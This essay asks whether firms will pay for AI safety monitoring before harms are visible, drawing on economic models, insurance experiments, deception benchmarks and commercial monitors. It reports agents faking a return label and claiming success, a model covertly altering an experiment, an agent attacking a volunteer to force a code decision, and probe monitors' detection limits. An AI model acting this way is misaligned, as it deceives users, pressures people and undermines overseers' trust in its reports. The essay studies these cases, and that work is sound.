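# Will the market pay for AI safety before harms are visible, and should safety tools be built ahead of demand?

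## What is being asked, and who could buy AI safety

AI safety products are tools and services sold to reduce harm from AI systems. They include tests of a model before its release, software that monitors a model in use, interpretability software, which examines a model's internal workings, and outside audits. Some of the harms they address have already cost companies money, but others have not yet cost anyone anything, including the worst that researchers describe, such as an AI system operating outside any human control. Companies routinely pay to keep a loss from happening again, but it is less clear that anyone will pay to prevent one that nobody has suffered. If nobody will, someone still has to decide whether to build the tools before there is demand.

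Suppose a retailer handles its returns with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A vendor offers the retailer a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's report to staff does not match what the agent did. The retailer has never seen such a mismatch.

Researchers have seen agents mislead users in simulation. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on everyday errands in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, with added pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from an apparent superior. One errand was to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The misleading run received the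 higher score for task completion. An AI judge compared each run's reports with the log of its actions. Among the runs on which it reached a clear verdict, the share it classed as deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are not rates for ordinary office work, since the researchers built the tasks to create a conflict. But the label case shows how a company could run agents for months without noticing deception, because a false report of success looks the same as a true one.

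Detection is possible but produces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on transcripts replayed through a second model. The probe for outright false claims caught 57 per cent of the runs that contained them when set to raise false alarms on 2 per cent of innocent turns, and 19 per cent when set to 1 per cent. The runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, the 2 per cent setting would flag roughly one honest run in four.

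Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect. By the company's own figures, it stops 93 per cent of severe failures in a synthetic test set and adds 3 to 5 per cent to the cost of running the agent. It blocks data leaks, deletions and outages, and leaves exaggerated reports to slower checks that can wait a few minutes. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) claims that Apollo already sees coding agents lying strategically to their users in production, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so. The company also concedes that security buyers struggle to judge what a monitor is worth to them, because the cost of any particular bad action is hard to quantify.

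### Latent harm, and why a need is not yet demand

For the retailer, deception by its agents is a *latent harm*, meaning one that is possible or likely but has not yet cost the potential buyer anything. A *visible harm* is a loss that has happened and that potential buyers know about. If a false report has already cost the retailer money but no one has checked the report, the loss will not affect the budget. Incidents also stay private. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Two of these came from companies that shared them anonymously.

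A *warning sign* is an event or test result that reveals a danger without causing the full harm. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, use the phrase for test results. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro act as a research agent on a fictional project it had objected to, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered the experiment. They had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the count is little evidence of how often they happen in real use.

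Real events can be warning signs as well. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents related to scheming in conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share. Many of the incidents did real damage, but none was catastrophic. When an agent deletes a firm's files, the firm suffers a visible harm, and everyone else gets a warning sign about agents trusted with more important things.

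Other writers include people's reactions in their definitions. AI Impacts, a research group, records a usage in which a warning sign is any event that increases concern about an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival or future. The essayist Gwern objects that the related phrase "warning shot" has become circular in practice, because people say they will believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it. His example is deception by language models, which sceptics promised to take seriously when a model deceived someone without doing real harm. Defining the event separately from the reaction allows for the possibility that a danger becomes visible and nobody buys AI safety in response.

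A need for a safety tool exists wherever a harm is likely enough and bad enough to be worth preventing, but demand requires a buyer with a budget who will pay a price at which somebody can supply the tool. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its incidents, if applied. Even specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring for an evaluation in which agents exceeded their instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

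A buyer who weighs only money will pay for a tool when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the loss as the buyer sees it, *L* the part of the loss that would fall on the buyer, *d* the share of such losses that the tool prevents, and *c* its yearly cost. If the retailer spends $1 million a year on agents, Apollo Research's figures imply a running cost of $30,000 to $50,000 for a monitor. Set against a possible loss of $1 million, the purchase pays only if managers put the yearly chance of that loss above roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Managers who have never seen an agent deceive anyone may put it close to zero.

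### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about whether the market will provide AI safety often run together three claims:

- Demand will appear before the harm does.
- Demand that appears only after the harm is soon enough.
- Someone should build the tools before demand appears.

An example shows how the two questions differ. Suppose the first serious harm comes in month 12, customers ask for a safety tool in month 13, and the tool takes 18 months from starting work to being in use. If work starts when customers ask, the tool is in use by month 31. That is soon enough for a much worse harm in month 40, even though there was no demand before the first harm, but too late for one in month 24. Early demand doesn't guarantee that a tool will be ready in time either. If customers ask in month 6, they get the tool in month 24, a year after the harm they foresaw, unless someone started building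 it before they asked.

Even where demand will come too late, building ahead may not be right. A tool made for today's agents may fail on their successors, or it may work but go unused because nobody will pay to run it. In either case, the money would have been better spent elsewhere. Building ahead can also be right where late demand would have been soon enough, if early work is cheap or the first firm in the field earns a good return. *AI safety as a YC startup*, an essay on building an AI safety company in the start-up programme Y Combinator, argues that people will pay once they feel the pain and that most of the pain lies in the future, but that more founders should still start now.

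### Who could buy, and whose loss they would prevent

| Buyer | What it would be buying | Whose loss it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, who train AI models | Evaluation and interpretability software, simulated attacks, control of their own agents | Their own, from incidents, lawsuits and delayed releases; in part their customers' and the public's |
| Deployers, who put models to use | Monitoring, limits on what agents may do, audits of models they buy in | Their own and their customers' |
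| Insurers | Standards, audits and loss records, to decide whom to cover and at what price | Their own, once they have taken on a policyholder's risk |
| Governments | Tests of advanced models, protection for public services | The state's and the public's |
| Philanthropic funders | Research and early tools that no one else will pay for | Other people's |

These groups differ greatly in number and reach. The founder's essay describes a small market, mostly researchers in AI laboratories and government. Deployers are far more numerous, and BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* lists observability platforms and run-time guardrails among the things they might buy. Insurers want a way to tell good risks from bad. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* gives the example of the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. Governments can buy tools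 themselves and require others to buy them. Philanthropic funders are the only group in the table whose reason to pay does not depend on losses to themselves or to people they answer to, but their budgets are limited.

Harms fall into three groups according to who bears them and whether anyone can learn from them.

Some harms fall on the buyer. These include the leaks, deletions and outages that Watcher Live blocks, and the top of its severity scale is an action catastrophic for the organisation that runs the agent. Losses to the buyer's customers also fall partly on the buyer, through refunds and lost business. One would expect a market to form first for preventing these harms, because the buyer benefits from the safety it pays for.

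*External harms* fall on people other than the company that caused them and its customers. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's code for a public software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The volunteer was nobody's customer, so in the inequality above, *L* for whoever ran the agent is close to zero unless a court or public anger makes them bear the loss. A court can make a defendant pay only up to what it owns. A company unable to pay for all the damage it could cause is *judgment-proof*, and has no financial reason to prevent the part it could not pay for.

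Some catastrophes may leave no chance to learn from them. Markets for protection usually improve through repetition, as losses lead to claims, claims inform prices and prices encourage precautions, but a catastrophe of this kind would end that process at the first loss. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would give no warning, and that any disaster mild enough to serve as one would come from a much weaker system, so people might draw the wrong lesson. Gwern reports the opposing argument, that weak models will try and fail many times before a capable one succeeds. The hundreds of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected give this argument some support, since present systems do fail often and publicly. But the essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning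 shot as successful only if effective action follows, so small failures that companies absorb as a cost of business would not qualify.

The same behaviour can belong to any of these groups, depending on where the agent works. A false report about a return label costs a retailer a refund. Shaffer Shane and colleagues worry about similar covert misbehaviour in military systems and critical infrastructure. A retailer's willingness to pay for a monitor doesn't show how much protection would be worth in those settings.

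### Why sales of assurance and security are not the whole answer

Two kinds of product already sell. *AI assurance* measures, evaluates and communicates whether an AI system is trustworthy, and a third party often provides it. *AI security* protects AI systems and the data they reach against attack, leakage and excessive permissions. Sales of these products do not measure demand for protection against AI risks in general. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the British market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that most users of assurance seek it to limit risks to their reputation. That motive works well for harms that would make the news but poorly for harms that no one has yet imagined happening to them. Of the business leaders DSIT surveyed, 98 per cent knew of risk assessments, but only 35 per cent knew of red-teaming, which uses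 simulated attacks that might expose an unfamiliar danger. DSIT also found no established way to check that assurance products work, so a purchase may reflect demand for a certificate more than for safety.

Security buyers pay mainly to keep out intruders and protect secrets. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn, who is building such a business at Apollo Research, distinguishes problems with large-scale demand, such as models that leak company information or that users trick into bypassing safeguards, from problems that matter for far more capable AI, such as scheming. He argues that the two overlap because access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also hinder a misaligned model. Where they overlap, companies that buy security also get some protection against latent harms. Outside that area, a company can spend heavily on AI security and nothing on checking whether its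 agents are honest.

### What could settle it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A firm deciding whether to build safety tools ahead of demand faces much the same choice with its own money, and the evidence available to it is very uneven.

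Benchmarks and lists of incidents measure the need for AI safety, but imperfectly. Bengio and colleagues note that AI models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a good test result may not carry over. Economic models can show under what conditions a buyer would pay early, given assumptions about what the buyer knows and which losses it must bear. Experiments and insurance records can help show whether real people behave like that buyer, though they mostly concern dangers with a known track record.

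The timetable above uses invented dates for when the harm occurred, when customers arrived and when the tool worked. Histories of earlier safety markets provide real dates, but they are biased because they cover only dangers that left people alive to form a market. The AI market is the most direct evidence of who pays and for what, but it is young, and many of its figures come from sellers. Insurance, liability law and advance purchase commitments (binding promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a stated standard) help show whether someone can create demand that would not have arisen on its own.

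## What economic models predict about paying for safety early

The retailer's decision about a monitor depended on the part of a loss that would fall on the retailer. Economists who model safety spending split that part into the size of the whole loss and the share that the buyer bears, because a loss can be enormous while the buyer's share of it is small. A firm then buys a safety tool when

perceived fall in the yearly chance of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss the firm bears > yearly price

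In an invented example, an AI system has a true 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. A tool that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society an average of $2.5 million a year, more than twice its cost. Whether a firm buys the tool depends on the firm and what it believes about the risk.

| Who decides | Perceived yearly chance | Loss that counts | Yearly value of the tool | Worth $1m? |
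|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1% | $500m | $2.5m | Yes |
| A firm that bears 20% of the loss | 1% | $100m | $0.5m | No |
| The same firm after an incident elsewhere | 3% | $100m | $1.5m | Yes |
| A firm with only $50m to lose, after the incident | 3% | $50m | $0.75m | No |

The danger, the tool and the price are the same in all four rows. The firm that bears 20 per cent of the loss buys the tool if it estimates the yearly chance of the loss at more than 2 per cent. For the firm with $50 million to lose, the threshold is 4 per cent. A firm that bore the whole loss would buy at anything over 0.4 per cent, so it could underestimate the danger by half and still make the right decision.

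In the third row, the firm buys only because it overestimates the danger. The true chance is still 1 per cent, but the firm's estimate is three times as high, which happens to make up for the $400 million of harm that it ignores. If someone corrected the estimate, the firm would cancel the order. Better information about a danger can therefore reduce demand for protection when most of the harm falls on other people.

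### Harm to outsiders, and firms that cannot pay

Suppose the $400 million that the firm ignores is all external harm, the most familiar reason for a market to supply too little safety. Customers who might be hurt can refuse to buy, which gives a company some reason to protect them, but outsiders can't apply that pressure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose failure could injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as its occupants, and predicts that companies will spend too little on preventing injuries to people outside the vehicle.

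Many computer security breaches impose costs on people outside the company that was breached. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, cites the 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau, which exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. Much of the cost fell on those people, on other financial institutions that faced more fraud, and on the US government, some of whose employees with security clearances had their finances exposed. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), described the resulting underinvestment as rational, which means that a company can spend too little on security even when it understands the danger.

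The law partly determines what share of a loss a firm bears. Moore retells a comparison of retail banks in the 1990s. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, while British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN. The technology was much the same in both countries, but Britain had far more fraud per head. This fits the purchase rule, because American banks bore a larger share of the loss and so would save more by preventing fraud. It doesn't prove that liability made the difference, since the two countries could also have differed in other ways.

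For AI, Bengio and colleagues expect weak incentives where harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". When a harm is diffuse, the firm's share in the rule is small because few of the people affected have enough at stake to sue. The share is also small when nobody can trace the harm, and tracing is hard when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user all contributed to the harm and the developer has not published how it manages risk. Delay reduces the present value of the loss. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $100 million loss ten years away counts for about $39 million today, which would cut the value of the tool in the second row from $500,000 to less than $200,000.

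The price in the rule can also include lost sales. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If a month of testing costs $1 million in fees and $5 million in lost sales, it has to be worth at least $6 million to the firm before the firm will pay for it. This makes safety products that delay a release harder to sell than ones that run alongside a system already in use.

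Stricter liability does not solve the separate problem of judgment-proofness, which arises when a firm has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If courts made every firm liable for the full $500 million, the tool would be worth $2.5 million a year, at the true 1 per cent chance of harm, to a firm that could pay the full damages. It would be worth only $250,000 a year to the firm with $50 million, because that firm can lose no more than it has. If the possible harm were $5 billion, the tool would be worth $25 million a year to society but still $250,000 to the firm. An insurer that had agreed to cover more of the harm would have its own reasons to insist on the tool, but only if someone had required the firm to buy the insurance.

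For the largest harms, every company is judgment-proof. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes an anonymous expert who observes that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, while nobody would be left to hold them liable if an AI system escaped control and killed everyone. The expert concludes that developers will rush and underinvest in safety. This is one respondent's argument, not a finding of the survey, and it leaves out that the developer's owners and staff would die too, which might well matter more to them than damages. But the expert could reply that each developer's staff are also in danger from other developers' AI, and that buying safety tools for their own company's models wouldn't protect them from it.

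### Unknown odds and the case for waiting

In the example, someone knows that the true chance is 1 per cent, but nobody knows the true chance of a latent harm. Moore describes a similar problem with cyberattacks, even though they are common. Companies prefer not to disclose attacks, and those that do avoid discussing what the attacks cost, so firms that have not yet been hit cannot easily estimate the odds or the damage. When a harm has never happened to anyone, there are not even undisclosed records to draw on, and managers judge its chance from test results, arguments and the opinions of people they trust.

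A firm in this position may do better to wait, even when buying now would pass the purchase rule. Suppose the firm that would bear $100 million thinks there is one chance in five that the danger is real, with a yearly chance of loss of 5 per cent, and four chances in five that there is no danger at all. On average this comes to the same 1 per cent. Suppose also that the tool costs $4 million once, instead of $1 million a year, and lasts ten years. If the danger is real, halving it saves the firm $2.5 million a year. Leaving discounting aside, buying today has an expected gain of

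1/5 × $25 million − $4 million = $1 million

But if a study will settle the question within a year, the firm can wait for it and buy only if the danger turns out to be real. It loses one year of protection and has an expected gain of

1/5 × ($22.5 million − $4 million) = $3.7 million

So the firm waits, which is reasonable. Waiting avoids a four-in-five chance of wasting $4 million, in exchange for one unprotected year that costs the firm $500,000 on average.

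The firm in this example prefers to wait for three reasons. First, the tool is a one-off expense, so buying it by mistake is costly; waiting would gain the firm much less if it were paying for a subscription it could cancel each year. Second, the information arrives soon, and the firm doesn't have to suffer the loss to get it. Third, most of the loss falls on other people. For society, which bears all $500 million, buying now is worth $21 million and waiting is worth $21.7 million, which is nearly the same. If the harm were somewhat larger or the study slower, buying at once would be better for society, but the firm would still prefer to wait. Waiting gains nothing when no test can settle the matter before the first loss and that loss would be final, as in the worst AI scenarios.

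Each company would also prefer that a competitor adopt a new kind of agent before it does. If the early adopter suffers the first accident, the others learn about the danger without being harmed themselves.

### Safety that rivals can copy

Information is one of several things that spill over from firms that pay for safety to firms that don't. Suppose ten similar developers would each gain $500,000 a year from a new method for detecting deception in their models, and the research costs $1 million a year. Together they would gain $5 million a year, but if one developer funds the research and then publishes the method or loses staff to competitors, the other nine get it free. The developer that paid would be $500,000 a year worse off, so none of them funds the research.

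Economists call a good *nonrival* when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and *nonexcludable* when people who don't pay can't practically be stopped from using it. Moore notes that security knowledge is nearly always nonrival, but that suppliers can often choose whether to make it excludable. Microsoft once limited security updates to customers with verified licences, but later gave them to everyone because insecure machines endangered its paying customers too.

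A safety company that turns the same detection method into licensed software can charge each of the ten developers $150,000 and cover its costs, while each buyer still gains. Spillovers therefore hurt research more than products, and they hurt a company less when more of its value is in software, data and service rather than in a published idea. But developers who don't pay go without protection, which matters to everyone else if the harm is external.

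An accident at one AI firm can also hurt the others. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a market of private regulators for AI firms, includes a disaster that affects the whole industry, for instance by provoking a government backlash. If a rival's accident could put a firm out of business, every firm has some stake in safety across the industry. But each firm pays only for the part of the benefit it receives, and the firms whose systems most need attention may be the least willing to pay.

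### Quality that buyers cannot see

All of this assumes that the firm knows what the tool does. If a vendor promises to halve the chance of a loss and the buyer doubts it, the buyer will expect a smaller reduction.

The economist George Akerlof used the used-car market to show how buyers' doubts about quality can drive out good products. In Moore's version, a town has twenty cars for sale that look alike, ten worth $2,000 and ten worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart would offer at most the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. Moore thinks the market for secure software works the same way. Customers cannot check whether software is as secure as the seller claims, so they will not pay extra for security. They choose on what they can see, such as the interface and the price, and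 developers then work on those.

AI safety products have the same problem. After the incident, the firm in the example valued a working tool at $1.5 million a year. If some vendors sell tools that do nothing and the firm can't tell which, it will pay $1 million only if it believes more than two in three vendors are honest and competent. Below that share, good vendors lose customers because of the bad ones. DSIT found that nobody has an established way to check assurance products, which suggests that buyers have reason for such doubts.

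The quality of a safety tool is harder to judge than that of a used car, whose owner finds out within weeks if it is bad. A *credence good* is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as medical treatment or car repairs. Protection against a rare loss is close to being one. If firms without the tool have a 1 per cent chance of a loss each year, about 90 per cent of them would get through ten years without one, compared with 95 per cent of firms with the tool. No single customer could learn from its own experience whether the tool had worked, although it would notice a loss that the tool failed to stop.

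Customers do see false alarms every day. Zhang and colleagues' probe detects outright false claims, and they could halve its false alarms only by letting it miss far more of the runs that contained such claims. A customer who sees only the alarms might well prefer the setting with fewer alarms. Competition for such customers could push vendors towards monitors that raise few false alarms but miss most of the problems they are meant to catch.

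Customers can also lack information about a company's security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients from attack. Because clients cannot observe what a firm spends on security, firms spend too little, even though they may try to signal that they are careful. In the model, a regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum level of security spending or by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to firms. This implies that an AI deployer with excellent monitoring may find it hard to charge more than a careless competitor, at least until something goes wrong.

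### How much protection is worth buying

The purchase rule covers one tool at one price. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, asked how much a firm should spend when it can choose any amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a company with a set of information to protect, such as a customer list. They write *v* for its vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more on security, and *L* for the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss is therefore *v* × *L*. If the company spends *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and its net benefit is

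[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before. Spending is then optimal when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In one of their numerical examples, an attack is certain to succeed without further spending and would cause a loss *L* of $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves the attack's chance of success, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000 for a net benefit of $100,000. Spending $200,000 cuts the chance to a third, but the extra $100,000 prevents only about $67,000 of expected loss. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss without further spending.

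For two broad families of *S*, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent, and is often well below it. In the invented example, this limit gives roughly the same answers as the purchase rule. At the true chance, the firm that bears $100 million has an expected loss of $1 million a year, so it should spend at most about $370,000, and the tool is too expensive. After the incident, the firm perceives an expected loss of $3 million, which raises the limit to about $1.1 million, just above the tool's price.

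In the second family of functions, protecting a very vulnerable system costs so much that the firm does best not to protect it. With one set of values, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A company that believed its AI agents were nearly impossible to secure could therefore reasonably spend nothing on securing them. It could also stop using them, but the model does not include that option.

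The 37 per cent figure has become a rule of thumb, but it holds only under particular conditions. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied to every function that met their general assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. In one case he constructed, enough spending can nearly eliminate the threat, and the best amount to spend approaches half of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best amount approached the whole expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites later proofs that the 37 per cent ceiling holds when *S* is *log-convex*, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Patching and training might meet this condition, but a safety method that achieves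 little until it is complete, and then nearly solves the problem, would not.

Fixed costs matter more for early buyers. Gordon and Loeb treat security spending as an addition to what a firm already has, so even a small sum does some good. But a company with no AI safety staff has to hire people and connect a monitor to its systems before it gets any protection. When Gordon and Loeb add such a fixed cost to their model, firms that still buy spend more in total as a share of their expected loss, but more firms buy nothing, and if the cost is large enough, nobody buys. The first customers for AI monitoring are therefore likely to be companies with large security departments, for which the extra cost is small.

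The firm in their model also faces a single threat and is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares about the average loss and not about how widely losses vary. They say risk neutrality is unrealistic for immense losses and that their model is not meant for catastrophes. A firm that feared ruin would spend more than the model's optimal amount. So the 37 per cent ceiling is not evidence that a small budget is enough for the gravest AI risks.

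### Competing deployers and one developer

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model has no competitors or suppliers, but a company that uses AI usually has both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first in the series Bengio chairs, found a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It relied instead on general theory, which gave cause for concern, and on the counterargument that a company could lose its reputation over an unsafe release. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) has since modelled an AI supply chain in which firms pay for safety because of their reputations.

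One developer sells access to a language model to two or more deployers that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it may also give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such errors rarer. The companies act in a fixed order:

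1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer separately over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, since a company that moves early will anticipate what the others do later. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

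*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the second term is the cost of safety errors. The deployer trains the model on *k* examples and the developer trains it on *n*. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. The exponent β measures how quickly errors fall as the number of examples grows, in line with regularities researchers have found in training large models.

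Each deployer therefore has a target for the total amount of safety. The deployer makes up any shortfall in the developer's work, and spends nothing if that work exceeds the target. The target rises with the cost of errors and the size of the market, and falls as training becomes more expensive.

Competition can push the target above the level that would earn the industry the most money. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the customers have only moved from one agency to another. With invented numbers, Tsoy's formulas imply that five deployers selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1, each aim for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

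The public does not necessarily get too much safety. Tsoy calculates the level that would maximise profits and consumers' gains from the product combined, and the five deployers' target is only 9 per cent above it. With two deployers, the target can never be above that level, and it is 13 per cent below when their products are moderate substitutes (0.5 on the scale). This calculation leaves out injuries to consumers that the deployers do not pay for. When Tsoy adds these injuries, the best level usually rises if training can prevent most of them. It can fall if many errors are unavoidable, because a safer product sells more and so produces more of the remaining errors.

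The developer, by contrast, loses nothing directly when a chatbot makes a mistake. It benefits from safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer model, and in each negotiation it gets part of the extra value. If it gets half, a dollar of safety training that is worth $1.50 to the deployers together brings the developer 75 cents, so it will not spend the dollar. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do the work, but they negotiate one by one, after it has chosen its investment. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore underinvest. But its work improves every deployer's product at once, and with enough deployers it can invest so much that they don't need to add anything.

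The effect of the developer's underinvestment depends on whether deployers can make up for it. As long as deployers are still paying for their own training, they fill the gap and total safety stays the same, but the industry pays more for it because several companies repeat work that one could have done for all. Total safety falls when deployers have stopped investing. It would presumably also fall if the AI had a fault that deployers could not correct with their own data, such as a tendency to deceive that came from the original training. In Tsoy's economic model, deployers can improve everything that matters, and this may be the assumption that fits advanced AI least well.

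Making the developer liable does not always raise safety investment. If a regulator shifts part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer recovers the cost through higher fees, and nobody's safety investment changes. Adding new liability to what deployers already face raises investment when training can prevent most of the errors. Otherwise, the new liability may lower investment by making the whole business less profitable.

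Minimum standards raise safety in the model, or at worst leave it unchanged. A standard for deployers has no effect if it is below their own target. If it is higher, they train up to the standard, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A standard for the developer makes it invest more, and the deployers cut back, but never by enough to reduce total safety. If either standard is too strict, deployers may give up AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy contrasts this with work by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak regulation can reduce safety. Their model has a single deployer and different assumptions about costs and bargaining. Two reasonable models differ on whether a weak rule helps, which is a good reason not to rely on either for policy. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly, and the AI safety market does not yet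 supply such audits reliably.

The most important limit is on the kind of harm. Tsoy covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic remarks and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The mathematics reflects this restriction by assuming that errors rise in proportion to use, that more training reduces them along a smooth curve, and that every deployer knows what they cost. Deployers can learn that cost quickly from a chatbot that handles thousands of conversations a day, but they can't learn it from a disaster that has never happened, and the cost of such a disaster could exceed everything the companies own. The model gives a reason to expect paying customers for protection against frequent, visible mistakes. It would be wrong to apply its result about competing deployers to latent harms, where a deployer that spends more may gain no customers.

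### How fast perceptions change

None of these models predicts when a firm will come to believe in a danger. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm makes all its decisions at a single moment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their work to attacks that arrive in bursts, but most later writers have kept the original's fixed probabilities. In Tsoy's model, companies move in sequence, but they know the costs of error from the start. The models also leave out the people inside the firm. Gordon and Loeb mention that senior managers and the head of security may want different budgets, but they set the matter aside.

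The firm described earlier saw a one-in-five chance that it faced a danger with a 5 per cent yearly chance of an accident, and a four-in-five chance that it faced no danger. If the firm were perfectly rational, a year without an accident would lower the one in five only to about 19 per cent, because a quiet year is weak evidence of safety. After ten quiet years it would still be 13 per cent. A single accident would prove the danger real and immediately raise the firm's estimate of the yearly chance of an accident from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Its demand for safety would therefore fade slowly in quiet years, jump after an accident and then stay high, because later quiet years could not disprove the danger.

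If real managers forget faster than that, demand may not last long enough for anyone to supply it. In the invented example, the incident raised the firm's estimate of the chance to 3 per cent, and the firm would pay $1 million a year while its estimate stayed above 2 per cent. Suppose the estimate then falls by a quarter each year, and a vendor that started work on the day of the incident needs 18 months to build the tool. By the time the tool is ready, the estimate is 1.95 per cent, and the firm will no longer buy it.

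## How people and managers buy protection against rare losses

The vendor in that example lost its sale because the customer's fear faded before the tool was ready. Studies can test whether real buyers forget that quickly, and whether they think about a rare loss before it happens. Much of the evidence comes from insurance, where experimenters can set the odds and official records show how many people bought cover and when. Insurance pays for a loss instead of preventing it, but as with a safety tool, the buyer spends a definite sum now because of something that will probably not happen.

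### Choices in the laboratory

Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) that people bought more insurance against likely, small losses than against rare, large ones. Participants imagined drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000. In one urn a single ball was blue, and anyone who drew it lost 1,000 points. In another, 250 balls were blue, and anyone who drew one lost 4 points. Participants could buy insurance for one point, which was the average loss in every urn. A cautious person would insure the first urn before the other, because losing 1,000 points is much worse than losing 4.

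They discussed two explanations. One is that each further point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. The other is that people ignore any danger whose probability is below some threshold. A threshold would be worse for sellers of AI safety products because, under the purchase rule, a buyer who rounds the probability down to zero would disregard even an enormous loss.

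But the result seems to depend on how the experimenter presents the risk. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna risks with the same odds, but stated the odds as losses per thousand instead of balls in an urn, and the losses in money instead of points.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urns (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
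|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

These students preferred to insure against the rare, large losses, and the pattern was the same when Theil set the premium above or below the average loss. He then pooled four groups from three studies, 491 people in total, and concluded that the use of urns and points had produced the 1977 result. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only four groups and they also differed in country and language. Even among Theil's students, about 40 per cent turned down fairly priced insurance against the largest loss.

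Participants in the original urn game could not lose real money. In a later experiment, participants earned up to $60 in a quiz, then decided whether to insure those earnings in each of 18 gambles, knowing that one gamble, picked at random, would count. When the average loss and the mark-up on the premium were the same, they bought more insurance against less likely losses. If households still fail to insure against disasters, low probability alone is probably not the reason.

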